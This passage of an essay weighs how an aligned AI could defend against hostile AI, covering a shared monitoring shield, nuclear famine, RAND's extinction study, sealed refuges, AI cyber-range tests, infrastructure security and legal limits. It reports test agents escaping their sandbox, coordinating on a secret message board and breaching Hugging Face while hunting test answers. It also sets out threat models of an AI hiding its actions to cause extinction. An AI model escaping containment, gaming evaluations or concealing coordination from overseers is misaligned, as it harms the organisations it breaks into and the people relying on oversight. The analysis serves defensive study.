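Somebody would also have to control the shield. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, proposes a way to avoid giving that power to any single government or machine. Many parties would run devices that monitor each other as well as the environment, and the network would act immediately against any device that broke the rules. The designs would be public, and everyone would switch the system on at the same time. To protect privacy, the network would reveal information to people only if that information met conditions agreed beforehand.

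Peterson and colleagues see a serious problem with their own plan, and write that they see "no simple answer" to it. Engineers could probably simulate such a shield long before anyone could build it, which would give rivals time to agree on a design. But each side would know that another might be able to build it first, and might strike before the shared system was ready, so even a side that wanted peace could have a reason to attack first.

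Mutual watching works if most of the watchers are honest or at least don't collude. If hostile systems ran nine tenths of the devices, they could treat the aligned tenth as malfunctioning. The aligned side would do better to put its own sensors around the places people need most than to try to police the planet.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nuclear war would threaten food mainly through smoke. Soot from burning cities could rise into the upper atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out, and dim the sun for years. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) used models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate that more than 2 billion people could starve after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most of these deaths would occur in countries that had not been bombed.

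These estimates depend on how much soot rises high enough, which is hard to predict. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated the fires from a regional war and found a much smaller effect on the climate. The estimates also assume that countries stop trading food and make only limited changes to what they grow and eat, so they describe what would happen without a good response.

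David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce set out such a response in their book *Feeding Everyone No Matter What*. Mushrooms can grow on dead wood, factories can turn wood fibre into sugar, and some bacteria make protein from natural gas. Other foods need some light but tolerate cold, dim conditions. Jehn and colleagues (2024, *Earth's Future*) modelled seaweed farms in tropical seas and found that they could grow the equivalent of 45 per cent of humanity's food needs within 9 to 14 months. Part of the harvest would go to animal feed and fuel, since people can't live mainly on seaweed.

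Stored grain would last only a few months, so people would have to ration food until the new sources produced enough. The main limit on seaweed is how quickly people can build the farms, and the other foods need working factories, power and transport. An enemy that also attacked these could turn a shortage into a famine. Building trial plants and stockpiling equipment before a war would therefore help a great deal.

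This case is more promising for an aligned minority than mirror bacteria. The soot settles within about a decade, so the defender only has to supply a fixed amount of food until the sunlight returns. That amount doesn't grow with the other side's strength, unless the other side keeps attacking the supply.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* examines whether an AI could kill every human, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

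| Means | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way to cause extinction | People are too many and too dispersed, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland |
| Engineered disease | Possible, but the team couldn't determine how likely | Isolated communities would survive unless the AI also reached them |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | Some industrial gases are far more powerful than carbon dioxide and last for centuries |

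Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, RAND expects that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that some people would survive the resulting winter. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since people could move towards the poles.

The team also identified four things that an AI would need:

- the aim of causing human extinction
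- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintenance

RAND concluded that an AI lacking any of these would fail. A defender can therefore try to deny it the last three, even if nothing can change its aim. Heating the planet, for example, would take chemical production on an enormous scale, so monitoring that production would make the attempt harder to hide.

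The study is a reasoned judgement by three researchers, and it offers reassurance only about extinction. Vermeer writes that a global catastrophe or social collapse was "not enough" for the team, so a war that starved 5 billion people would count as survivable. The team also mostly examined the three means separately. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's warning that a capable enemy might combine several of them, and that a small surviving population could die out in the next natural disaster.

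In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects that a superintelligent attacker could use means that RAND didn't think of. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to control. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone else.

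One surrender is weak evidence for a numerical estimate, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country. But the objection does undermine RAND's main reassurance, that people who are scattered, suspicious and free to hide are hard to kill. Being scattered protects people much less once they have lost control of their food, power and movement.

### Industry on a planet its owners don't need

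Vermeer says that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. For planetary heating, the team reasoned that an AI would have to hide its actions from human observers. That reasoning holds only if observers could stop what they saw. In Critch's Production Web scenario, people see the danger and still can't stop the automated companies. Such companies could endanger people without hiding their actions or intending harm.

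Waste heat alone could become a problem. Humanity uses energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, which adds only 0.04 watts of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface. A hundred times as much would add about 4 watts per square metre, slightly more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Freitas's slow replicators would give off heat at about the same rate, so an economy that used this much energy would harm the climate in much the same way as a swarm of hostile machines.

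At 3 per cent growth a year, energy use would take about 156 years to rise a hundredfold. An economy of machines that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in less than seven. Nearly all of this energy would become extra heat if it came from nuclear power or was beamed down from space. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

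A hotter planet would also be a problem for machines, since they need to get rid of heat. But a data centre can tolerate temperatures that would kill a wheat crop, and its owner can pay for more cooling. Human industry isn't an encouraging precedent, since its owners have warmed the planet even though they need it to be habitable.

Some of the damage would also be hard to undo, so a defender who won an argument about emissions ten years late might be unable to restore the earlier climate. United Nations University's *Earth System Tipping Points* lists large ice sheets, coral reefs, the Amazon and deep ocean circulation among the systems at risk of abrupt change, and says that passing a tipping point in any major system would be catastrophic.

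Factories are easy to detect because satellites can measure the heat and gases they release. The defender's problem is to make their owners accept limits, such as a cap on waste heat, protected farmland, or a requirement to put new industry in space. An AI that was indifferent to humans might agree if the limits barely hindered it, but a hostile one would not. The limits would probably be much easier to agree on before the factories were built, because afterwards the aligned side would be asking a stronger party to tear them down.

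### Sealed refuges

If the whole planet can't be protected, some people might still survive the dangerous years in sealed refuges. Vermeer says that a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the human population. Refuges for so few people look cheap, although their cost depends on conditions outside and how long those conditions last.

After a nuclear war, a refuge would mainly need food. At half a kilogram of dry food per person per day, 5,000 people would need about 9,000 tonnes for ten years, roughly a shipload. They wouldn't need a sealed air supply once the radioactive dust had settled. The powerful greenhouse gases in RAND's heating scenario last for hundreds or thousands of years, so people would need cooling and a permanent supply of food. Mirror bacteria might never go away. A refuge could take in filtered air and sterilised water, but nobody inside could safely return to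 living outdoors.

Any refuge meant to last for generations has to grow its own food, which takes a lot of power. A person burns about 100 watts of food energy. If lamps and crops together turn 1 per cent of the electricity supplied into food energy, each person needs 10 kilowatts of electricity. The table uses that figure and an invented building cost of $1 million per person.

| People inside | Building cost | Power for food | Share of humanity left outside |
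|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $5 billion | 50 megawatts | Over 99.9999% |
| 1 million | $1 trillion | 10 gigawatts | 99.99% |
| 80 million | $80 trillion | 800 gigawatts | 99% |
| 8 billion | $8,000 trillion | 80,000 gigawatts | None |

The last row would take more than 20 times the world's present electricity supply. Growing bacteria for protein would need less power than growing crops under lamps, and robots might make building much cheaper. But the $1 million figure could be far too low. Biosphere 2, a sealed complex of greenhouses in Arizona, cost about $150 million and housed eight people from 1991 to 1993, or nearly $19 million per person. Oxygen inside fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. Nobody has kept thousands of people alive in a closed system for even a year.

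The refuges would also need protection from whatever had ruined the world outside, and a few large ones would be much easier to find than RAND's scattered communities. Ten refuges of 5,000 people each would cost $50 billion on the table's assumptions, about a seventh of the price of respirators for the world's essential workers. If each had a 50 per cent chance of lasting and they failed independently, there would be a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one lasted. The advantage of building ten would disappear if they all used the same air system and the attacker knew how to disable it.

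Even if the refuges worked, nearly everyone alive today would be outside them. Seed banks and frozen cells could preserve some species, but nobody knows how to rebuild a rainforest from them. Refuges therefore protect against extinction but hardly against mass death, unless AI makes them cheap enough for most people to have a place. Until then, people outside would have good reason to resist a plan that spent heavily on refuges while leaving their own air and food unprotected.

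## Can software, power and water systems be protected?

People outside a sealed refuge need electricity and clean water, and computers control much of the equipment that supplies both. An attacker on another continent who took over those computers could cut off a city's supply. AI systems already attack and defend computer networks, so researchers can measure how well attack and defence each perform, which nobody can yet do for mirror bacteria.

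### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds imitation computer networks called cyber ranges and tests whether AI models can take them over without human help. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from first exploring a company's network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that people would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this Anthropic model became the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

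Another range, Cooling Tower, more closely resembles power and water systems. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs pumps and turbines. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, but the May version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

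Both networks were small and had no active defenders. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a better protected company network with no deliberate way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI announced on 1 December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

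| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
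| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to solve Zero Energy, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An attack of that length starting at 5:30 p.m. would finish just before 9 the next morning, so a company whose security staff work only office hours might miss it.

Zero Energy had automatic protection software, but no security team, human or AI, was watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, and a setup mistake let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The missing security team matters most because it removed the attacker's dilemma, the need to stay hidden through every step, so the models could set off any number of alarms without penalty.

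Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the December result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the simulated network may be safer than many real ones.

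Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges in which models have to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top "Elite" category. It is unclear how long the Elite challenges will remain unsolved. In February AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete reliably had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost a sixfold increase each year. The next two leading models improved faster than that trend.

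### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 capable AI agents broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, when they escaped from their isolated test environment, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The research organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, estimated that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They coordinated it on a secret message board, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

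Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that they were searching its data for answers that would help them pass the test, though METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. A Hugging Face employee said the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved fairly cautiously.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out its own role four days later and then moved to contain the agents. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked for its Hugging Face login credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been. Cancelling credentials is a routine measure that doesn't require an advanced AI.

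The incident is somewhat encouraging for defenders, because an outside company detected hundreds of cooperating agents within days. But the agents had already got in by then, and destructive agents might already have done damage. OpenAI could see far more of what the agents were doing, yet it missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The behaviour had first appeared in its research environment more than two months earlier. An aligned AI watching a rival company's systems from outside would have much less information.

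### Giving defenders the best models first

Attackers and defenders use the same skill to find software flaws. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender gains the advantage once it has found nearly all of them, but this assumes that each flaw is repaired as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, repair involves several steps that an attacker can skip. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and release it, and then every user has to install it.

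AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by June. Through a similar programme called Daybreak, OpenAI plans to widen access to its models and loosen their restrictions on cyber work.

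Glasswing's public record shows how far repairs can fall behind. The security company VulnCheck has followed the ledger in which Anthropic records what happens to each flaw. The table's September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and its November figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

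| Flaws reported by Anthropic | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 |

In two months the total grew by nearly 12,000 and recorded fixes grew by 15. Programmers may have made some fixes that the ledger doesn't record, and VulnCheck has an interest in the subject because it sells information about software flaws. But even if the true number of fixes were ten times the recorded number, it would be only about 6 per cent of the total.

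One reason for the delay is that the people who maintain free software, often volunteers, have to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a separate Anthropic scanning tool. Anthropic claims that 94 per cent of its findings are real. Even if that is right, a maintainer who receives 100 reports has to check them all to find the six that are wrong.

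The same organisation can both find flaws and fix them. IBM and Red Hat say they have found and fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java software, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). They also adapt each fix to the older versions that customers still run, so customers don't have to upgrade everything at once. But they haven't named the software or said how serious the flaws were, so outsiders can't judge how much the fixes improve security. AISI has tried using AI to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, which a system's owner can correct without waiting for anyone else.

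The head start may be short. GPT-5.5 matched the April version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones by May. Haigh expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to trail the best models by four to six months and so reach roughly Astra's level of hacking skill during 2027. By comparison, Glasswing took seven months to record 217 fixes.

Restrictions on who can use a model can fail too. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into forbidden hacking work, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals and access lists are meant to stop people from misusing a model, so they would do little about a misaligned model that attacked on its own initiative from inside the company that built it, which is roughly where the Hugging Face attack began.

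### Organisations that patch late

A software repair protects only those who install it. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone distinguish the few companies that invest heavily in security from "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, employ too few security staff and install updates late. They cite the low share of British businesses with a policy of prompt updates, and a finding that only 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check besides the password) and only 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the previous year.

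They argue that such companies have got away with this because skilled attackers are scarce. A criminal group has to choose its targets, so it ignores firms that it expects would bring in less than the attack costs. Suppose an attack on a small manufacturer would bring in $5,000 on average but take $20,000 of skilled labour. If AI reduced that cost to a few hundred dollars, the firm would become worth attacking even though its security had not changed.

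Murphy and Stone made this argument in 2025, and the $168 cost of solving Zero Energy supports it, though a simulation leaves out much of what a real attack would cost. Their reasoning applies even more strongly to a misaligned AI, which doesn't need to profit from attacking a waterworks if its aim is to harm people. They also think fear of prison discourages many human attackers, whom investigators often identify from habits in how they work, but an AI system has no reason to fear prison.

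The other problem is speed. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the repair. Murphy and Stone cite research from 2017 in which human experts took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. At that speed, a company that installs repairs after two weeks is protected a week before the attack is ready. If AI reduces the time to one day, the same company is exposed for 13 days after every repair, or about five months of the year if there is one serious flaw a month. Murphy and Stone therefore warn that companies that lag behind will need to do more than match today's best defenders. The NCSC now advises organisations to install repairs within hours.

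Some delays happen before users can install a fix. On 16 October 2026 the makers of Pillow, a widely used program for handling images, released a fix for a critical flaw. GitLab's *Pillow CVE-2026-112900* (2026) shows that ten days later the fix was still missing from two current releases of Debian, a popular version of the Linux operating system. By then, nobody had reported an attack that used the flaw.

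The problem is easiest to solve where users don't have to decide to install updates. A small firm that keeps its data with a large cloud company benefits from that company's security team, and most phones update themselves overnight. But automatic updates give whoever controls them a way into every machine at once, so the update system has to be extremely secure.

### Machines that can't stop for repairs

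Software is harder to update in a pumping station than on an office computer, because the station may have to run day and night and its owners must first test that the update won't disrupt the machinery. The equipment often lasts for decades, outliving the support for its software. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* summarises an NCSC report which found that the energy sector has many old systems that nobody meant to connect to the internet. Some can't run modern security software. The NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states.

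The NCSC advises organisations to replace internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, repair or monitor, or to take them offline. Disconnection is cheap and stops attackers who have no other way in, however skilled they are, but engineers then have to visit sites they used to control remotely. Physical safety devices also help. For example, a spring-loaded valve opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever commands the computer sends.

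Staff who can run the equipment by hand are another defence. In December 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Although the attackers controlled the computers, workers drove to the substations and restored the supply within about six hours by operating the switches themselves. This defence could disappear as companies automate. A water company that replaces its local engineers with an AI system may save money for years, but it may have nobody left who knows how to open the valves after an attack.

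The outcome is much worse if an attack damages machinery. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed in 2007 that computer commands alone could wreck a large diesel generator. Power grids depend on very large transformers, which manufacturers usually build to order. In recent years, buyers have had to wait two years or more for one. A country can restart its computers in days, but if it lost most of its large transformers at once, it might be short of electricity for years.

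### Proving that software is correct

Formal verification can protect software without requiring defenders to find each flaw before attackers do. Engineers write a mathematical description of what a program must and must not do, then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. Testing can show only that the program works in the cases someone has tried. If the proof is valid and covers the right properties, attackers won't find any of the kinds of flaw it excludes, however long they search.

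This would especially help an aligned minority, because a rival with nine times the computing power can't overturn a correct proof. The minority could also use proofs from an AI system it doesn't fully trust, because a small, well-understood program can check each step. People would still have to check that the proof was about the right thing.

The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. In *seL4* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that its 8,700 lines of code did what its specification required. The proof took about 20 person-years, including building many of the tools. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later sponsored a project that used seL4 on an unmanned helicopter. Testers who were given control of the camera software couldn't use it to reach the flight controls.

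Verifying 50 million lines of ordinary software at the rate of the seL4 proof, about 435 lines per person-year, would take some 115,000 person-years. AI that can write code and proofs might reduce this enormously. Murphy and Stone accept that verifying all software may become realistic for some well-equipped companies, but they don't think it is realistic for most others, which struggle even to install updates. A waterworks, for example, would benefit from a verified program only after installing it in place of the old software.

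A proof also depends on its assumptions. If the description leaves out a danger, the program can match it and still be unsafe. In 2018 researchers revealed Spectre and Meltdown, two weaknesses in common processors that could leak secret data even when programs were correct. Proofs about software also don't stop an employee from giving away a password. The NCSC report found that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways. Two of the four were deceptive messages and the misuse of valid accounts, which correct code does little to prevent.

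Formal verification therefore looks most useful for small programs that stand between an intruder and the machinery. A pump controller could accept only commands that keep the pressure within safe limits, with a proof that no message can make it do otherwise. An intruder might still read the water company's email, but it couldn't use the controller to burst the pipes. If a country needed 100,000 lines of such code, producing them would take about 230 person-years even at the old rate. Most of the cost would come from installing the new controllers, but they are probably the closest thing in computer security to a lasting advantage for defence.

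### Life without power and water

Most successful attacks on computers don't kill anyone. After a hack described as AI-powered, some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days, which is serious for people waiting for benefits but rarely fatal. Losing electricity is more dangerous. When New York lost power for about a day in August 2003, roughly 90 more people died than usual, according to Anderson and Bell's *Lights Out* (2012). Texas attributed 246 deaths, many of them from cold, to the winter storm of February 2021, when millions of homes lost power, some for several days.

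People can survive much longer failures if help arrives. In *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, Kishore and colleagues (2018) surveyed households after the September 2017 storm. On average, they had gone 84 days without electricity and 68 without water. The survey suggested about 4,600 extra deaths by the end of the year, with a plausible range of about 800 to 8,500. A later study for the island's government estimated just under 3,000. Interrupted medical care was a major cause. Even 4,600 deaths would be only about 0.14 per cent of the population, but ships and aircraft brought in food, fuel and generators from places that still had power.

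Water service has to be restored soonest, because a person with nothing to drink usually dies within about three days, and sooner in great heat. Waterworks need electricity for pumping and treatment, and many towns store only about a day's supply. Backup generators can keep the water running for as long as someone can deliver diesel. Most cities have a river or lake nearby, so thirst alone wouldn't kill everyone who lost their tap water. Many would drink dirty water instead, at the same time as sewage pumps stopped working and hospitals ran short of fuel.

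An attacker could also make water unsafe without stopping the flow. In Milwaukee in 1993, a parasite got through a treatment plant by accident and made about 400,000 people ill before officials understood what was wrong. A defender therefore needs to test the water with instruments that don't rely on the plant's computers.

Trucks can replace a failed water supply for one city. People need about 3 litres a day for drinking, so a million people need 3 million litres, or 100 tankers that each carry 30,000 litres. A common minimum in refugee camps is 15 litres a day, which also covers cooking and washing, and supplying that would take 500 tankers. A country of 70 million people would need 7,000 tankers a day for drinking water alone or 35,000 for the refugee-camp minimum, and the trucks would compete for fuel with hospitals and food deliveries.

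Nobody has measured what would happen if a whole modern country lost power for a year. William Graham, who chaired a US commission on electromagnetic attacks, told Congress in 2008 that perhaps 30 million Americans, a tenth of the population, could survive the loss of infrastructure by living off the land. He was guessing from how many people the country had once supported as a rural economy, and his figure leaves out rationing, repairs and help from abroad, though people often repeat it as a forecast that 90 per cent would die. Still, modern farming and food distribution could hardly feed a large country for long without power, so huge numbers of deaths are plausible.

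The defender can therefore tolerate many short failures, as long as it can restore supplies within days and the failures don't all happen together. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and attacking them all at once used to be impractical because their equipment and staff differ. An AI attacker could attempt all of them for about $8 million if each attempt cost $168, as solving Zero Energy did. The real cost might be far higher, because Zero Energy wasn't a waterworks and nobody was guarding it. Many attempts would also fail. If 1 per cent succeeded, tankers and repair crews could probably reach all 500 places in time, but if half succeeded, crews would have to restart 25,000 waterworks in about three days.

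## How much does caring about bystanders weaken the defender?

If a hostile AI shut down thousands of waterworks, the quickest way to stop it might be to cut off electricity to the computers the AI runs on. But hospitals may depend on the same grid, so the blackout could kill some of the people it was meant to save. This is *collateral damage*, harm to people or things that were not the target. Unlike an attacker that doesn't care about people, an aligned defender has to take this harm into account.

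Caring about people also weakens a defender because a rival can threaten to hurt them, and because the defender has to obey their laws and perhaps wait for their approval. No experiment seems to have measured how much any of this weakens a defender, so the evidence consists of arguments, calculations with invented numbers and comparisons with human conflicts.

### Cutting the power

Suppose a hostile AI runs in 20 data centres on a regional grid that serves 10 million people, and the defender can black out the whole region. The data centres have enough generator diesel for two days, the hospitals have enough for four, and the waterworks store one day's supply of water. In a blackout, taps would run dry a day before the attacker lost any computing power. If the attacker had stored a month's fuel, the hospitals would lose power weeks before the data centres did.

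New York's one-day blackout in 2003 caused about 90 extra deaths in a city of 8 million. At that rate, five days without power would kill about 560 people in this region, and probably more once the water ran out.

Whether the blackout is worth it depends on how likely it is to stop the AI. If the AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people, leaving it alone kills 10,000 people on average. A blackout that was certain to stop it would save far more people than it killed. But if the AI has copies in other regions that reduce the blackout's chance of stopping it to 5 per cent, the blackout would save 500 people on average and kill about 560.

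A defender that cares about people can therefore still use force that harms some of them, but it needs better information than its rival. It has to know where the attacker is and whether the strike will work, while an attacker that doesn't care about bystanders can strike without knowing whether it will succeed.

A RAND exercise suggests that this information may be hard to get. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it might have spread too widely for any response to work well. Participants formed these opinions in a game, but the opinions show how much a careful defender's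 plans can depend on identifying the attacker.

The handicap is much smaller if the defender can strike precisely. Many large data centres have their own substation, and switching that off need not affect a hospital. The defender can also prepare by giving hospitals and waterworks more backup fuel. But a rival could make harm to bystanders harder to avoid, for example by running hospital software on its own servers, so that even a precise strike would interrupt patients' care.

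### Human shields and the law of war

An AI that did this would be using patients as human shields. Armies have long faced the same problem, and a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out rules for it. Under the rule of distinction, armies may aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

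The treaty also forbids the use of human shields, but if one side breaks this rule, the other must still protect civilians. Shields can therefore deter an army that obeys the law, though not always, because a sufficiently valuable target may justify some civilian deaths.

The rules still allow a great deal of harm. In 1991 the American-led coalition bombed much of Iraq's electricity system, and water and sewage treatment then broke down. *Effect of the Gulf War on Infant and Child Mortality in Iraq* (Ascherio et al., 1992) estimated that about 47,000 more children than usual died between January and August 1991. That figure also includes the effects of sanctions and the postwar uprisings, so the bombing of power stations caused only an unknown share of the deaths.

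Proportionality also requires weighing lives against military advantage, which nobody knows how to do exactly. The comparison is in one way easier for an aligned AI, because its military aim is to save lives, so both sides can be measured in lives. But the people it protects may not accept the result. Those who live near the data centres could reasonably object to dying to avert a 1 per cent risk to everyone else.

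### Threatening people

A rival can also exploit the defender's concern for bystanders without attacking. It might demand half of the aligned side's computing hardware and threaten to release a plague if the aligned side refuses. Christiano makes an exception for human fragility because of this kind of threat.

In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden points out that Taylor's theorems about coalitions don't apply to threats of this kind, because no player in her games can destroy the prize. In the real world a player can threaten to destroy it, and Finnveden expects the results to be unpredictable.

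The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied nuclear strategy, described the power to hurt as bargaining power in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He had argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a side can strengthen its position by giving up some of its choices. For example, an army that burns the bridge behind it makes its promise to stand and fight believable. A defender could likewise commit itself never to give in to threats.

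To see when this works, suppose the rival gains G if the defender gives in, and carrying out the threat costs the rival c. If the defender refuses with probability p, and the rival always carries out its threat after a refusal, the rival can expect to gain

(1 − p) × G − p × c.

If the rival gains 10 when the defender gives in (G) and loses 2 when the defender refuses (c), the threat is profitable on average unless the defender refuses more than about 83 per cent of the time. If the defender always refuses, the threat can only lose the rival 2, so a rival that understands this has no reason to make it. This result depends on the rival's aims and on what it already knows.

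| The rival's situation | Does a firm refusal remove the reason to threaten? |
|---|---|
| It wants hardware, and carrying out the threat is costly | Yes, if it believes the defender will refuse |
| Carrying out the threat costs it nothing | Only weakly, since it has nothing to lose by trying |
| It benefits when people die | No, and it may attack whatever the defender does |
| It committed itself before it learned of the refusal | No, the commitment came too late |
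| It wants to frighten other victims | No, because they may pay |

The defender also has to persuade the rival that it would refuse, even if millions of people might die. Human leaders would be under enormous pressure to give in, and an AI that obeys them could hardly promise more than they would allow. If the rival wrongly expects them to give in, the policy of refusal won't deter the threat, and those people may die when the defender refuses.

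Kidnapping offers some evidence, on a much smaller scale, about the effects of refusing to give in to threats. Even with many real cases to study, researchers disagree about whether refusal prevents threats. *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (Brandt, George and Sandler, 2016) estimated that successful negotiations encouraged 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013. But *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017) found no clear link between a country's willingness to make concessions and how often kidnappers targeted its citizens. It also found that hostages from countries that refused were much more likely to die.

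### What the law allows

Otto Barten and Sammy Martin argue in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025) that the law also handicaps the defender. An AI that does what its owners intend has to obey the law, because its owners are liable for what it does. A misaligned AI can hack into servers, steal money and use it to hire people. They suggest that the good AI LeCun expects to stop a bad one might not be allowed to do so.

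They describe five legal forms that a defensive AI could take, based on the organisations that fight human attackers today.

| Legal form | What it may do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend its clients' systems against clear attackers | It has few legal options outside those systems |
| Police | Use wider powers against lawbreakers | It may not act before someone breaks a law, or outside the state's territory |
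| Army | Act abroad without regard to an enemy's laws | It must obey the law of war and typically may not act against its own citizens or, presumably, their AI systems |
| Security service | Operate secretly at home or abroad, perhaps outside local law | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign | Run the state, or closely advise its leader, with any power the constitution allows | It may not break the constitution, and might need a democratic mandate |

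An attacker could look for gaps between these forms. If it gained power through legal persuasion, the police would have no crime to investigate. If it operated from another country, the police would have no authority there, and sending an army might start a war.

Ownership also affects whether a defensive AI can intervene. A company that realises its AI has gone wrong can let someone else's defensive AI shut it down. But the owner might want its AI to take over, or might not believe that it is dangerous. Barten and Martin think that in those cases perhaps only a police AI could intervene, and only after the suspect system had broken a law.

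The Hugging Face incident shows what a private defender can do within these limits. Hugging Face could cancel the login credentials the agents were using on its own systems, but it had no right to break into OpenAI's computers and stop the agents there, so it had to rely on OpenAI to do that.

Barten and Martin consider the legal limits "fairly hard", partly because an AI that broke the law would provoke a public backlash, and a more powerful AI would provoke a stronger one. They can imagine a backlash so strong that the AI would have to take over the world to keep acting even slightly outside the law. Their post is a rough classification, written partly with AI assistance, and it doesn't analyse any particular country's law.

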